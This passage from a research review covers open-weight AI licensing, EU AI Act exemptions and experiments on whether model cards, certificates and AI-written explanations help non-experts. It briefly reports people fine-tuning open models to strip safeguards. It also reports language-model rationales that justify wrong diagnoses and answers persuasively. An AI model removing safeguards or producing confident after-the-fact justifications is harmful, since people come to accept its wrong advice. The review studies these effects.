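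Few developers do this. Of the 500 models, 85% had an explicit licence but only 21% had a use policy. About 61% had permissive licences, which allow almost any use and may contradict a policy that forbids some uses. Alibaba, for example, has a usage policy for its Qwen models but releases most of them under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and the model cards don't mention the policy. US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a company links to without making sure users notice them.

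Chae and colleagues drafted a new card that would record which other models influenced the one it describes, and a version of the Apache licence that includes a use policy. Their most useful suggestion is probably to require fine-tuners to update or replace the card, because the original safety results don't automatically apply to a changed model. If the medicines firm had repeated the original tests, it might have found that the warnings had disappeared.

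The legal part of the plan is less secure. Open-source licences rely on copyright, and Chae and colleagues doubt that copyright covers weights, because it requires a human author. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet measured whether such a combination reduces misuse. They answer the objection that disclosures often don't help their readers by saying that their documents are for technically capable companies. That is a reasonable answer, but it means the patient benefits only if the app company reads the documents and acts on them.

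### How much of a licence reaches the app?

The licence terms that developers already attach often get lost. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, traced 124,278 chains, each running from a dataset on Hugging Face through a model to an application on the code-sharing site GitHub. They then selected the chains in which the dataset, model and application each had a permissive licence (MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause). These licences let people reuse a work if they pass on the licence text and any copyright notice.

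The selected chains contained 4,077 models. Using software that recognises licence texts, Jewitt and colleagues found the full licence text for 171 of them and a notice naming the rights holder for 197. Only 132 models, or 3.2%, had both, compared with 74.2% of the applications. Of the 2,104 applications linked to models that had both, only 121 included the model's notice. Large organisations did no better. Of 462 datasets and models from 15 of the best-known, 7 had both.

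The websites' design probably explains part of the difference. On GitHub, programmers usually put the licence in a separate file, while on Hugging Face most developers only name it in the model card. Hugging Face could presumably help by adding the licence's standard text automatically.

The audit shows that a label such as "MIT" is weak evidence that users have what they need to comply with the licence. Jewitt and colleagues avoid calling any particular use illegal. The 3.2% figure can't be generalised to all open models, because their sample covers only models with declared training data and a known application, and only about 7% of the models on Hugging Face declare their training data.

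Complete licensing paperwork is also a poor measure of accountability for harm. A missing copyright notice doesn't necessarily make a developer anonymous, since the model's page shows which account uploaded it. A complete licence wouldn't help the injured patient much either, because open-source licences typically disclaim warranties and limit the developer's liability, as Chae and colleagues explain.

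A follow-up, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), is more relevant to the proposal for binding use policies. It examined 232,270 chains and found that AI licences restricting how people may use a model survived only 4.2% of the steps from model to application. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has such a licence. Of 321 applications that used it and had an identifiable licence, 314 had dropped its category of licence. The researchers tracked labels rather than behaviour, so they didn't show that any of the 314 broke the rules. But a company that relied on an application's label would have no sign that the rules existed.

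### Open parts and unsafe wholes

Better documentation for every component might still not prevent the patient's injury. Suppose the original model gives correct warnings, and the fine-tuned version keeps them but moves them to the end of each answer. If the app company then cuts answers to two sentences to fit on a phone, the warning is lost even though each part works as its maker intended.

Engineers who work on *system safety* study accidents of this kind in cars and aircraft. They treat safety as a property of the whole system, including the people who operate it, because it depends on how the parts interact. For example, a brake and a piece of self-driving software can each pass their own tests and still be dangerous together.

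Paris and Rismani (2025), in *When Openness Fails*, apply this approach to openness. They distinguish what a developer releases from what people can do with it and from the benefits that are supposed to follow, such as independence from large companies. They imagine an organisation that releases the weights, code and training data of a language model for a minority dialect. By the usual standards the model is fully open, but it could fail to make the community more independent in several ways:

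- People may lack the money or skills to adapt the model, or face restrictive rules on their digital infrastructure.
- They may not know that "open source" means they can change it.
- Another organisation may own the training data and refuse to release later versions.
- Local institutions may adapt the model successfully at first but be unable to maintain it.

Paris and Rismani conclude that developers should assess openness for a particular group of users, in those users' circumstances and over time. Their scenario is fictional and they offer no measurements, so it can't show how often openness fails in these ways. But it shows why a checklist of released components can't establish that people have gained any control.

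The same reasoning is a problem for the rule that each company answers for its own layer. When harm comes from a combination of layers, every company can truthfully say that its own part worked. Someone has to answer for the whole, and the app company is the obvious choice because it chose the parts and can test them together. EU law partly follows this approach. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring among high-risk uses, so the bank in the earlier loan example would fall under the rules for deployers of high-risk systems. It would have to follow the system's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to exercise it. Those people also need information about the model from further up the chain.

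### What does the EU exempt open-source developers from?

The AI Act normally requires developers of general-purpose models to provide some of this information, but it exempts certain open-source models. The table is based on the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

| Duty | Most general-purpose models | Qualifying open-source models | Open-source models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
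| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add other models that it considers equally capable.

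To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information about how to use the model, including its capabilities and limitations. The licence must let anyone use, change and share the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not legally binding, exclude licences that allow only research or require large companies to pay. The guidelines permit proportionate safety restrictions, so a developer with a carefully written use policy can still qualify. A company that builds an app on an exempt model still has to follow the rules for its own product.

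The medicines firm would probably not have these duties either, but for a different reason. The European Commission treats a fine-tuner as the provider of a new model only if it has changed the model significantly, which roughly means using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Computing power is roughly proportional to the model's size multiplied by the amount of training data, so if the size is unchanged, the fine-tuner must use more than a third as much data as the original developer. If the developer trained on 15 trillion tokens, the firm would need more than 5 trillion, and it might have used only 15 million.

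This rule spares thousands of small developers a lot of paperwork. But computing power is a poor measure of danger, since a fine-tuner can remove important safeguards using very little of it. The guidelines don't cover liability, however, so the patient might still be able to sue the firm.

The Act gives two reasons for the open-source exemption. Open models support research and economic growth, and a developer that publishes the weights, architecture and instructions has already been highly transparent. The Commission accepts that weights don't necessarily reveal what data the developer used, which is why the duties on copyright and training data remain.

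Critics can apply the same argument to the documentation that the Act waives. A company can't learn a developer's test results or data-cleaning methods from the weights, and it may need both to build a safe product. Releasing the weights doesn't reliably make up for missing documentation, as the low transparency scores of DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba show.

Supporters of exemptions worry about small projects. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, describes a California law that required makers of operating systems to collect each user's age at account setup. The volunteers who run some versions of Linux would have had to redesign them, because those versions have no central accounts. Legislators later changed the rules to exclude software that people may freely copy and modify. Slater concludes that duties should match what each participant knows and controls.

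That principle supports an exemption for volunteers but not necessarily for Alibaba. A large company can give away a model, sell optional support for it and qualify for the exemption, as long as the model stays below the threshold for systemic risk. The duty to inform companies that build on the model seems the hardest to justify waiving, because only the developer has the information and a single public document could serve everyone.

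### Misuse and the concentration of power

Open weights also help people who intend to do harm. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and that altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The people responsible are often hard to find, and the original developer, who is easy to find, can't stop them.

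*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open weights would leave much of this danger in place, since researchers have also removed safeguards from a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's customer fine-tuning service. The point is sound, but the two cases aren't equal, because OpenAI could have closed the service, while nobody can withdraw the altered copies of an open model.

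A restriction in one country might also achieve little. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most capable open-weight models are Chinese, and cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that leading open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Lawmakers can instead prohibit particular uses. From December 2026, the AI Act bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, whatever model the systems use.

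Defenders of open weights think it would be more dangerous to leave powerful AI to a few companies than to release it. In summer 2026 Microsoft, Nvidia and more than 250 other organisations signed a letter arguing that open-weight models expand access, strengthen competition, give users more control and contribute to security. Some signatories stand to gain. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model. But parts of the argument have independent support. Casper and colleagues, who are mainly concerned with risk, say DeepSeek's release of R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the most advanced.

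Competition is another way to spread power. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that any company with servers can offer an open-weight model, so customers can switch hosts, and prices fall towards the cost of computing. A hospital that dislikes its host's terms can move the same model elsewhere or run it on its own machines. This gives customers power over hosts that no model card provides, but much less power over the few companies that can afford to train such models.

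The Manhattan Institute suggests a compromise in which American developers would get legal permission to cooperate on security and, in return, would regularly release capable open-weight models that had passed independent risk evaluations. The evaluations would take place at the last point when the developer can still decide against release. Evaluators would have to test versions with the safeguards removed as well as the official one, because some users will certainly remove the safeguards.

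## Does more information about an AI system change how much non-experts trust it?

People affected by AI are more likely to come across a notice, a label or a page of documentation than a model's weights, which most of them will never download. This information can change how much they trust the system only if they notice it and understand at least part of it.

### Do people read the documentation?

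Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky surveyed or interviewed 59 people who build AI systems and have experience with transparency. They found that these builders focused on accuracy and debugging rather than on helping users and affected people understand the systems' decisions.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), a proposal for testing how AI affects people, assumes that users, parents, teachers and clinicians are unlikely to consult technical papers or leaderboards before adopting a system. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure it. Researchers studying model cards usually give participants the card, so their results show how well people understand it but not how many would have opened it themselves.

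Privacy policies and terms of service offer a rough comparison. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network. About three quarters skipped the privacy policy, and the rest spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that takes about half an hour to read. 98% missed clauses in the terms of service that let the company share their data with employers and claim their first-born child as payment. The comparison is inexact because people have to accept terms of service to join, while nobody has to open a model card. People who do open one are probably more motivated, but there may be even fewer of them than there are readers of privacy policies.

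### What do readers understand?

Even motivated readers can misunderstand a model's documentation. *Interactive Model Cards* (Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 20 analysts who used AI models at work but had no degree in machine learning, statistics or computer science. The researchers first showed them a standard model card from Hugging Face for a simple model that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative. Almost half the analysts couldn't correctly say what the model did. Some thought it sorted text into some kind of categories, and one mistook the name of the training dataset for the model.

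The researchers then demonstrated an interactive card. It began with a short plain-language summary, included warnings about unreliable figures and showed how well the model worked for different groups of people. Readers could also type in their own sentences and dispute the model's result. Eighteen of the 20 found this card easier to read and understand, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work.

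Part of the improvement may have come from how the cards were presented, since everyone saw the standard card first and got a demonstration only of the second. Many of the changes that helped, such as better layout and less jargon, didn't require interactivity, so developers could make them to ordinary cards with little effort. Neither card helped much with questions of ethics and safety. One analyst agreed that a warning about unintended uses was important, but asked, "how would I know what [is] unintended?"

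Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Assessment Card*, compared a full report on an AI system's risks and benefits with a one-page card containing much the same content. Their 235 participants included 105 members of the public who matched the US population by age, sex and race. Each participant read about two invented supermarket systems, one that recognises customers' faces at the checkout and one that reads number plates in the car park, and got the report for one and the card for the other. After reading each document, the members of the public wrote an email either asking the supermarket to remove the system or thanking it for installing it, and gave their reasons.

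Two of the researchers graded the emails without knowing which document the writer had used. Members of the public averaged 2.92 out of 5 with the card and 1.91 with the report, and finished about a minute sooner with the card. They also scored higher with the card than professional AI developers did with the report (2.17), although the developers had a slightly different task. The grading favoured emails that covered several topics, such as data, risks and safeguards, and the card displayed these side by side. Still, giving specific reasons for an objection helps someone who wants to contest a system.

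Bracamonte and colleagues gave non-experts a long or a short model card. Readers found the long one harder to understand, but the short one made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy. A company that wanted to look trustworthy might therefore prefer the long card, even though its customers would understand it less well. This account of the study comes from Bogucka and colleagues, who didn't measure trust themselves.

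### Do explanations go with more trust?

A review of 90 studies found only a weak correlation between how explainable an AI system is and how much people trust it, although many researchers expect people to trust a system more when it explains itself. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined studies from 2017 to 2024, mainly of systems other than generative AI, and found an average correlation of 0.196, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The abstract calls this "moderate", but on the scale the paper uses, 0.1 to 0.3 is weak. Squaring the correlation gives about 0.04, so explainability statistically accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust.

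The 95% confidence interval is narrow, from 0.174 to 0.218, but it describes only the uncertainty about the average. The results of individual studies varied much more than chance would explain. Atf and Lewis put the variance of the underlying correlations at 0.009, which makes their standard deviation √0.009, or about 0.095. If they are roughly normally distributed, about 95% of them should lie in this range:

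0.196 ± 1.96 × 0.095 ≈ 0.01 to 0.38

The correlation between explainability and trust may be close to zero in one setting and moderate in another. There is also reason to be cautious about the average correlation, because 30 of the 90 studies measured trust with methods such as interviews and observation, and it isn't obvious how these produced a correlation.

A correlation also doesn't show that explanations cause trust, because someone who already likes a system may rate both its explanations and its trustworthiness highly in a questionnaire. Experiments can rule this out. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 participants looked at charts meant to show how a model had reached its answers, with or without an explanation written by a language model. The written explanations raised participants' reported trust from 3.76 to 4.01 out of 5 and their reported understanding from 3.61 to 3.96.

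Even this doesn't show whether the participants were right to trust more. Suppose explanations raise loan officers' trust by a quarter of a point for two models, one that is right 95% of the time and another that is right 60% of the time. Both results would count as evidence that explanations increase trust, but the officers with the second model might now accept more bad recommendations. Checking whether they rely on the model appropriately requires counting their correct and incorrect decisions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments that measured people's reliance on AI directly, also concludes that trust ratings don't show whether that reliance is appropriate.

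A good explanation may reduce trust. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) reports that when people looked at visual explanations of biased models, greater understanding went with lower trust. Supporters of transparency should welcome this result, but a company that judged its explanations by customers' trust scores would consider it a failure.

### Do certificates and labels work?

A certificate requires less of readers, who only have to recognise the mark and trust the organisation behind it. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could give any part of it to a financial adviser to invest. They randomly assigned each person one of four advisers, including an AI with a certificate from TÜV, a German testing organisation best known for inspecting cars, and an AI with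 a mathematical proof that it took clients' preferences into account.

| Adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Sense of understanding the adviser (1 to 5) | Average investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no information about quality | 3.16 | 2.95 | €51,673 |
| AI with a certificate | 3.06 | 3.16 | €54,454 |
| AI with a mathematical proof | 3.04 | 3.30 | €56,020 |
| Human with a certificate | 3.27 | 3.25 | €59,696 |

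The differences in trust and investment among the three AI advisers were small enough to be due to chance. Only participants' sense of understanding clearly rose, although a statement that somebody has proved a system correct explains little about how it picks investments.

The participants then learned how their investment had done over five imaginary years. Those whose adviser had made money rated its dependability 4.91 out of 7, and those whose adviser had lost money rated it 3.42. The researchers had told both groups that the market was partly responsible. A single result that depended partly on luck affected people's opinions far more than a certificate or a proof did.

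The experiment may understate the effect of real certificates, because its description of the certified AI warned that certification did not ensure the system worked correctly. Few companies would include that warning. But Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, also found that seals generally made no difference to people's trust in an AI system, except among those who trusted the organisation that issued the seal. Atf and Lewis describe a similar case in Vienna, where residents tried a tool that estimated their carbon footprint. Detailed explanations of the calculations hardly affected their opinion of the tool, and they trusted it largely because they believed it was made by researchers rather than a company.

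Scharowski et al. (2023) were more favourable in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, concluding from 12 interviews and a representative survey of 302 people that labels can communicate trustworthiness effectively and ease concerns about privacy. But people may value certificates more when asked about them than when making a decision. Tausch and colleagues cite a survey in which about 71% of investors who had used automated advisers called certification very important in choosing a financial adviser, yet the certificate in their own experiment had no clear effect.

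These experiments tested marks of quality, such as certificates, which indicate that somebody has examined a system. "Open source" means at most that somebody could examine it, so we can't infer from these experiments how people respond to those words.

### Better choices without more trust

Information can help people choose between AI systems without changing how willing they are to use AI in general. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) had 330 people make 30 decisions each, such as whether a hotel review was fake or whether to approve a loan. Participants could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%.

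Some participants could see an accuracy score for each system. All the good systems had high scores, but so did a third of the bad ones. If six of the ten systems were bad, someone who chose at random had a 40% chance of getting a good one and could expect a correct answer 45% of the time. Choosing from the six systems with high scores, four good and two bad, raised those figures to 67% and 65%. The researchers assumed that people would get about 55% right by themselves, so the scores should have made delegation worthwhile.

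Participants who saw the scores delegated about as often as those who didn't, so by that measure the information had no effect on their trust in AI. But they chose better systems and got about 0.8 more decisions right out of every ten. The gain was about 1.2 when only three systems were bad, but there was no clear gain when nine were bad, because three of the four high-scoring systems were then among them.

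Another group saw enough information to identify a good system with certainty. They still delegated only 58% of their decisions, even though few could have been right 90% of the time on their own. People may prefer to decide for themselves, or underestimate how often they are wrong.

This is encouraging evidence for simple labels, and it comes from people's choices rather than their opinions. But sellers in the experiment could not publish false scores, and people saw the scores as they made their choice. A figure deep in a long system card is much less likely to have the same effect.

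### Why do people trust others less for admitting that they used AI?

In another group of studies, disclosing AI use reduced trust. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), the university's account of the research, reports that students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted companies 18% less when the companies' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it.

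Trust fell even when people said they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had checked the result. It also fell among participants who often used AI themselves. It fell further when someone else exposed the use of AI. People who honestly disclose their use of AI therefore lose trust that others keep unless they are caught.

These results are compatible with the studies of explanations because they concern trust in a different party. Schilke and Reimann's *The transparency dilemma* examines whether disclosing AI use damages trust in the person who used it. Students who hear that a professor graded their essays with AI learn about the professor's conduct and may suspect a shortcut, but they don't learn how accurately the AI grades. A model card, by contrast, describes the accuracy and limits of a system that its readers already know is AI.

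A bank might tell a loan applicant that software helped to assess her application, and also that the software makes more mistakes about self-employed people. The first statement could make her trust the bank less, even if the software is better than the bank's loan officers. The second gives her a reason to ask for a review if she is self-employed. The Arizona experiments are therefore good evidence about notices of AI use, which the EU's AI Act requires in some situations, but weak evidence against publishing model cards. The loss of trust may also shrink as AI becomes more common, according to a University of Arizona article on the research.

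### Can other people read on the public's behalf?

Non-experts may still benefit from documentation if intermediaries such as journalists and nonprofits read it for them. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky also describe this role, but their description isn't evidence that it leaves the public better off.

Some of the best evidence comes from other industries. Erlei and colleagues summarise research which found that prominent hygiene grades led restaurants to improve their practices and drew customers to the cleaner ones, and that published ratings changed which health insurance plans people joined. Diners can benefit from a grade in the window without reading the inspector's report. But public report cards in health care also encouraged providers to select patients according to risk, which can improve a provider's figures without improving its care. Restaurants are also much easier to inspect and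 grade than a chatbot that people use for thousands of purposes.

Some evidence comes from AI too. Crisan and colleagues cite research showing that public audits reduced bias at the companies they targeted, compared with other companies. People could benefit from those improvements without reading anything. But auditors produce new evidence by testing a product, so the research supports outside testing more than it supports model cards.

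Documentation seems most likely to help professional buyers. Eighteen of the 20 analysts in Crisan's study said, without being asked, that the interactive card would help them share information with colleagues or clients. One described the many approvals needed to bring in a machine-learning tool and said such a card would be "a godsend".

Even professionals need documents that suit their work. In the study by Bogucka and colleagues, compliance experts scored 2.31 out of 5 with the full report and 3.59 with the one-page card. The same paper cites a finding by Kawakami and colleagues that the technical details in datasheets and similar documents often don't match the decisions regulators and civil society groups have to make. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* proposes a short "nutrition label" for AI that links to the underlying measurements and transcripts. A parent could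 read the label, and a journalist could follow the links to check it.

Intermediaries also have their own interests. A bank loses money when a loan model approves people who don't repay, and it finds out about each of those mistakes, but it seldom learns which rejected applicants would have repaid. Its purchasing staff therefore have good reason to check a model card for mistaken approvals, while applicants need someone, perhaps a consumer group, to check for mistaken rejections.

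## Do explanations help non-experts notice when an AI system is wrong?

A loan officer looking at an AI system's recommendation, or a patient reading a chatbot's opinion of a mole, usually has to decide alone whether to trust it. Journalists and consumer groups can't check each answer, so the loan officer or patient has to judge it by the accompanying explanation.

Bakdash and Kantarcioglu (2026) note that people generally find explanations written by language models understandable and convincing, but that researchers know less about how these explanations affect decisions. In most experiments so far, explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong.

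In 2021, before chatbots were common, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI system whether or not it was right. The researchers asked participants to judge the tone of product reviews and answer questions from a law-school admission test, with help from a system about as accurate as they were. The system and the participants made different mistakes, so anyone who could tell when to follow the system would have been more accurate than either alone. Participants did improve with the system's help, but adding explanations did not improve their accuracy further. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) lists several similar results, including a study in which people who saw standard explanations were less accurate than people who saw only the raw data.

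Most explanations in those years were charts, highlighted words or short notes. Language models can now write a fluent paragraph supporting any answer, so researchers have had to study the question again.

### Is this mole dangerous?

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest of these tests. The final version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, and its main figures match the earlier ones, according to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026).

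The researchers recruited 623 people without medical training and taught them a standard checklist for telling melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without an AI system's diagnosis. The system was right about ten of the 12, an accuracy of 83.3%, close to its performance in other tests. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of the system. The table shows the change in people's accuracy, in percentage points, compared with their unaided judgement.

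| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and a confidence score | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Diagnosis and a heat map of the important areas | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Diagnosis and similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Diagnosis and a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

All four versions improved accuracy on average, from 69.7% to 75.8% across the whole group. But there were only two possible answers, so a fall in accuracy on the AI's mistakes means that people accepted more of them. Compared with the diagnosis alone, the written explanation led people to accept about 5 more of every 100 right diagnoses and 6 or 7 more of every 100 wrong ones, so it made them more compliant but no better at spotting errors.

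The evidence that the four versions differ is moderate. The extra damage from written explanations when the AI was wrong was only just statistically significant (p = 0.035), and the differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance.

The researchers' own model made the diagnoses. They then gave the photograph and the diagnosis, right or wrong, to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, and asked it for brief written reasons. GPT-4V had no information about how the other model had reached its diagnosis, so its explanations could only be plausible justifications. The researchers also told it to list only criteria it was certain of, and they acknowledge that this may have made the explanations sound more confident.

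In one case the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation cited the different shapes of the mole's two halves. Such asymmetry is a real warning sign. GPT-4V rarely invented features; more often it cited genuine criteria that the mole met only partly or unclearly. Someone who has just learned the checklist hasn't seen enough moles to know, as a dermatologist does, how much asymmetry is normal.

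People also followed correct advice even when dermatologists had rated the accompanying text as poor. When the advice was wrong, written explanations made people's confidence a worse guide to whether they were right. Those who missed both of the AI's mistakes had been less accurate to begin with (65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the others), so the wrong advice tended to mislead the people who most needed help.

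Xu and colleagues collected these data in spring 2024, and language models have improved a lot since. A more accurate model would give people fewer wrong answers to accept, but if it also wrote better, its remaining wrong answers might be more convincing.

### Better on average, worse at catching mistakes

Whether the written explanations help overall depends on how often the AI is right. If *a* is the share of diagnoses it gets right, the expected change in a person's accuracy, in percentage points, is:

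with a written explanation: 13.4*a* − 21.1(1 − *a*)

with the bare diagnosis: 8.6*a* − 14.6(1 − *a*)

At the experiment's accuracy of 83.3%, the first formula gives a gain of about 7.7 points and the second about 4.7. The two gains are equal when *a* = 6.5 / 11.3, or about 57.5%. Below that accuracy, written explanations would do worse than bare diagnoses if the effects stayed the same at other levels of accuracy.

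However, nobody should use a system that inaccurate for this task. By the same formulas, the AI improves people's decisions only if it is right more than about 61% of the time when it gives explanations, or 63% when it doesn't. So whenever the advice was worth having, adding explanations would have led to more correct decisions on average, which is a fair point in their favor.

However, the average combines a gain when the AI is right with a loss when it is wrong. Over 1,000 diagnoses at 83.3% AI accuracy, adding written explanations would produce about 40 more correct decisions where the AI is right and about 11 fewer where it is wrong. If all errors matter equally, the net gain of 29 is an improvement. But if following a wrong diagnosis does more than about 3.7 times as much harm as ignoring a right one (40 / 10.8), the explanations do more harm than good. The harm could easily exceed that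 ratio if the AI's errors are mostly missed cancers, but probably wouldn't if they are mostly false alarms.

The trade-off matters most where the person is there to catch the system's errors. Suppose a bank keeps a loan officer in the process to notice bad recommendations. If an explanation raises her overall accuracy by making her agree with the system more often, she will catch fewer of its errors.

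*AI Transparency Paradox*, by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, found a similar trade-off among 257 medical students, who made 3,855 diagnostic decisions with a financial incentive to get them right. Explanations raised their accuracy by 4.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. These effects cancel out when the AI is right about 52% of the time (4.6 / (4.3 + 4.6)). In both experiments, explanations improve average accuracy if the AI is right clearly more than half the time.

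These break-even points are rough guides at best. People who saw an AI get half the cases wrong might become suspicious and stop following it, and the effects measured at 83% accuracy would then no longer apply.

### Are experts harder to mislead?

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, who had to name the disease in each photograph without a list of options. This time wrong advice had little effect on accuracy, whichever version of the system they used. The diagnosis alone raised accuracy most, by 25.8 points, compared with 17.7 for the written explanation, but that difference could be due to chance. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, MIT's account of the study, lead author Orson Xu says that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI's suggestion against it, while a non-expert may use the explanation to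 form an opinion.

This is plausible, but the doctors' resilience is less impressive than it sounds. Without AI, their first choice was correct only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could hardly make them much worse. The lay people started at about 70% on an easier task, so their accuracy could drop much more.

The doctors also ignored a lot of good advice. The AI was right in about 79% of their cases, but with its help their first choice of diagnosis was correct in only about 33%, and one of their top three was correct in about 60%. Some of what looks like resistance to the AI's errors may be a general reluctance to follow it, which also leads people to reject good advice.

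To separate expertise from the difficulty of the task, the researchers gave the same photographs to 320 medical students. The students relied on the AI more than the doctors did and were more often "deferential", the researchers' term for people who were correct only when the AI was. This supports the claim that experience protects people from the AI's mistakes. But the measure partly reflects lack of knowledge, because a student who ignored the AI and didn't know the diseases in the cases the AI got wrong would also count as deferential.

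Written explanations did have one clear benefit for the doctors, whose confidence matched their accuracy better than it did without AI, even when the AI was wrong. A doctor who knows when she is likely to be wrong can refer the patient to a specialist, which may be more valuable than a slightly better guess.

Specialists may benefit more directly from explanations. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with plain AI support and 82.7% when the system also gave explanations. The gain was unlikely to be due to chance, but only 34 of them improved, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Explanations seem to help most when readers already know enough to question them, although this form of transparency is meant to reach non-experts.

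### Judging answers that people can't check

People in the mole experiment could look at the photograph themselves. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested what happens when people can't work out the answer on their own. They gave high-school graduates difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the DeepSeek R1 model. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly.

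The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. A second also saw the model's *reasoning trace*, the text it generates while working towards an answer, and a third saw a short summary of that trace. The fourth read another model's argument, written afterwards, that the answer was right. The fifth read arguments for and against the answer.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
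|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

The difference between the two columns measures how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones, because people who couldn't would accept both equally often. People who read both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, and those who read a one-sided argument accepted the most.

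Palod and colleagues draw a sharper contrast in their abstract than their results support. They call reasoning traces and one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative", and say only two-sided explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points without changing acceptance of wrong ones, and people who saw them judged 60.4% of all answers correctly, the same share as people who saw both sides. One-sided explanations also widened the gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers, compared with no explanation.

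The groups are also too small to rank the versions with confidence. Each percentage in the table is based on about 100 judgements, so chance alone could produce a gap of roughly 14 points between two of them (1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 / 100) ≈ 0.14). The drop in accepted wrong answers, from 54% to 47%, is half that. The real margin is probably wider, because each person made several judgements and some people accept answers more readily than others.

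Participants said they couldn't solve some of the problems, which is the situation most like a non-expert's. In those cases, people who saw only the answer were right 46.7% of the time, which is about chance. The figure was 51.2% with a one-sided argument, 56.7% with both sides and 58.9% with a reasoning trace. All the explanations may have helped a little, although these subgroups are even smaller.

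People were poor judges of which explanations helped them. They said that 83% of the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written those arguments afterwards. They said the same of only 56.5% of the reasoning traces, which the AI had produced while working out its answer. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time but judged it correctly only 56% of the time. A company that chose explanations by asking customers which ones they found helpful might well end up with one-sided arguments.

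### Screening ideas and loan applications

Explanations can also change which kind of mistake people make. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social innovations. In the experiment, 228 people screened 48 proposals for improving health care. Some worked without AI, some saw an AI recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes all of them as experienced evaluators, but the Harvard Business School AI Institute says 72 were experts and 156 were non-experts.

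Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a technology firm's summary of results published in 2026, reports that people who saw an AI's recommendations made the same decision as the AI about 75% of the time, with or without a rationale, compared with 54% for people working alone. Recommendations without rationales brought people's decisions closer to those of a panel of four experts, but adding rationales cancelled the improvement. With a rationale, people were more willing to follow advice to reject a proposal, so they approved fewer weak ideas but also rejected more ideas that the panel considered promising.

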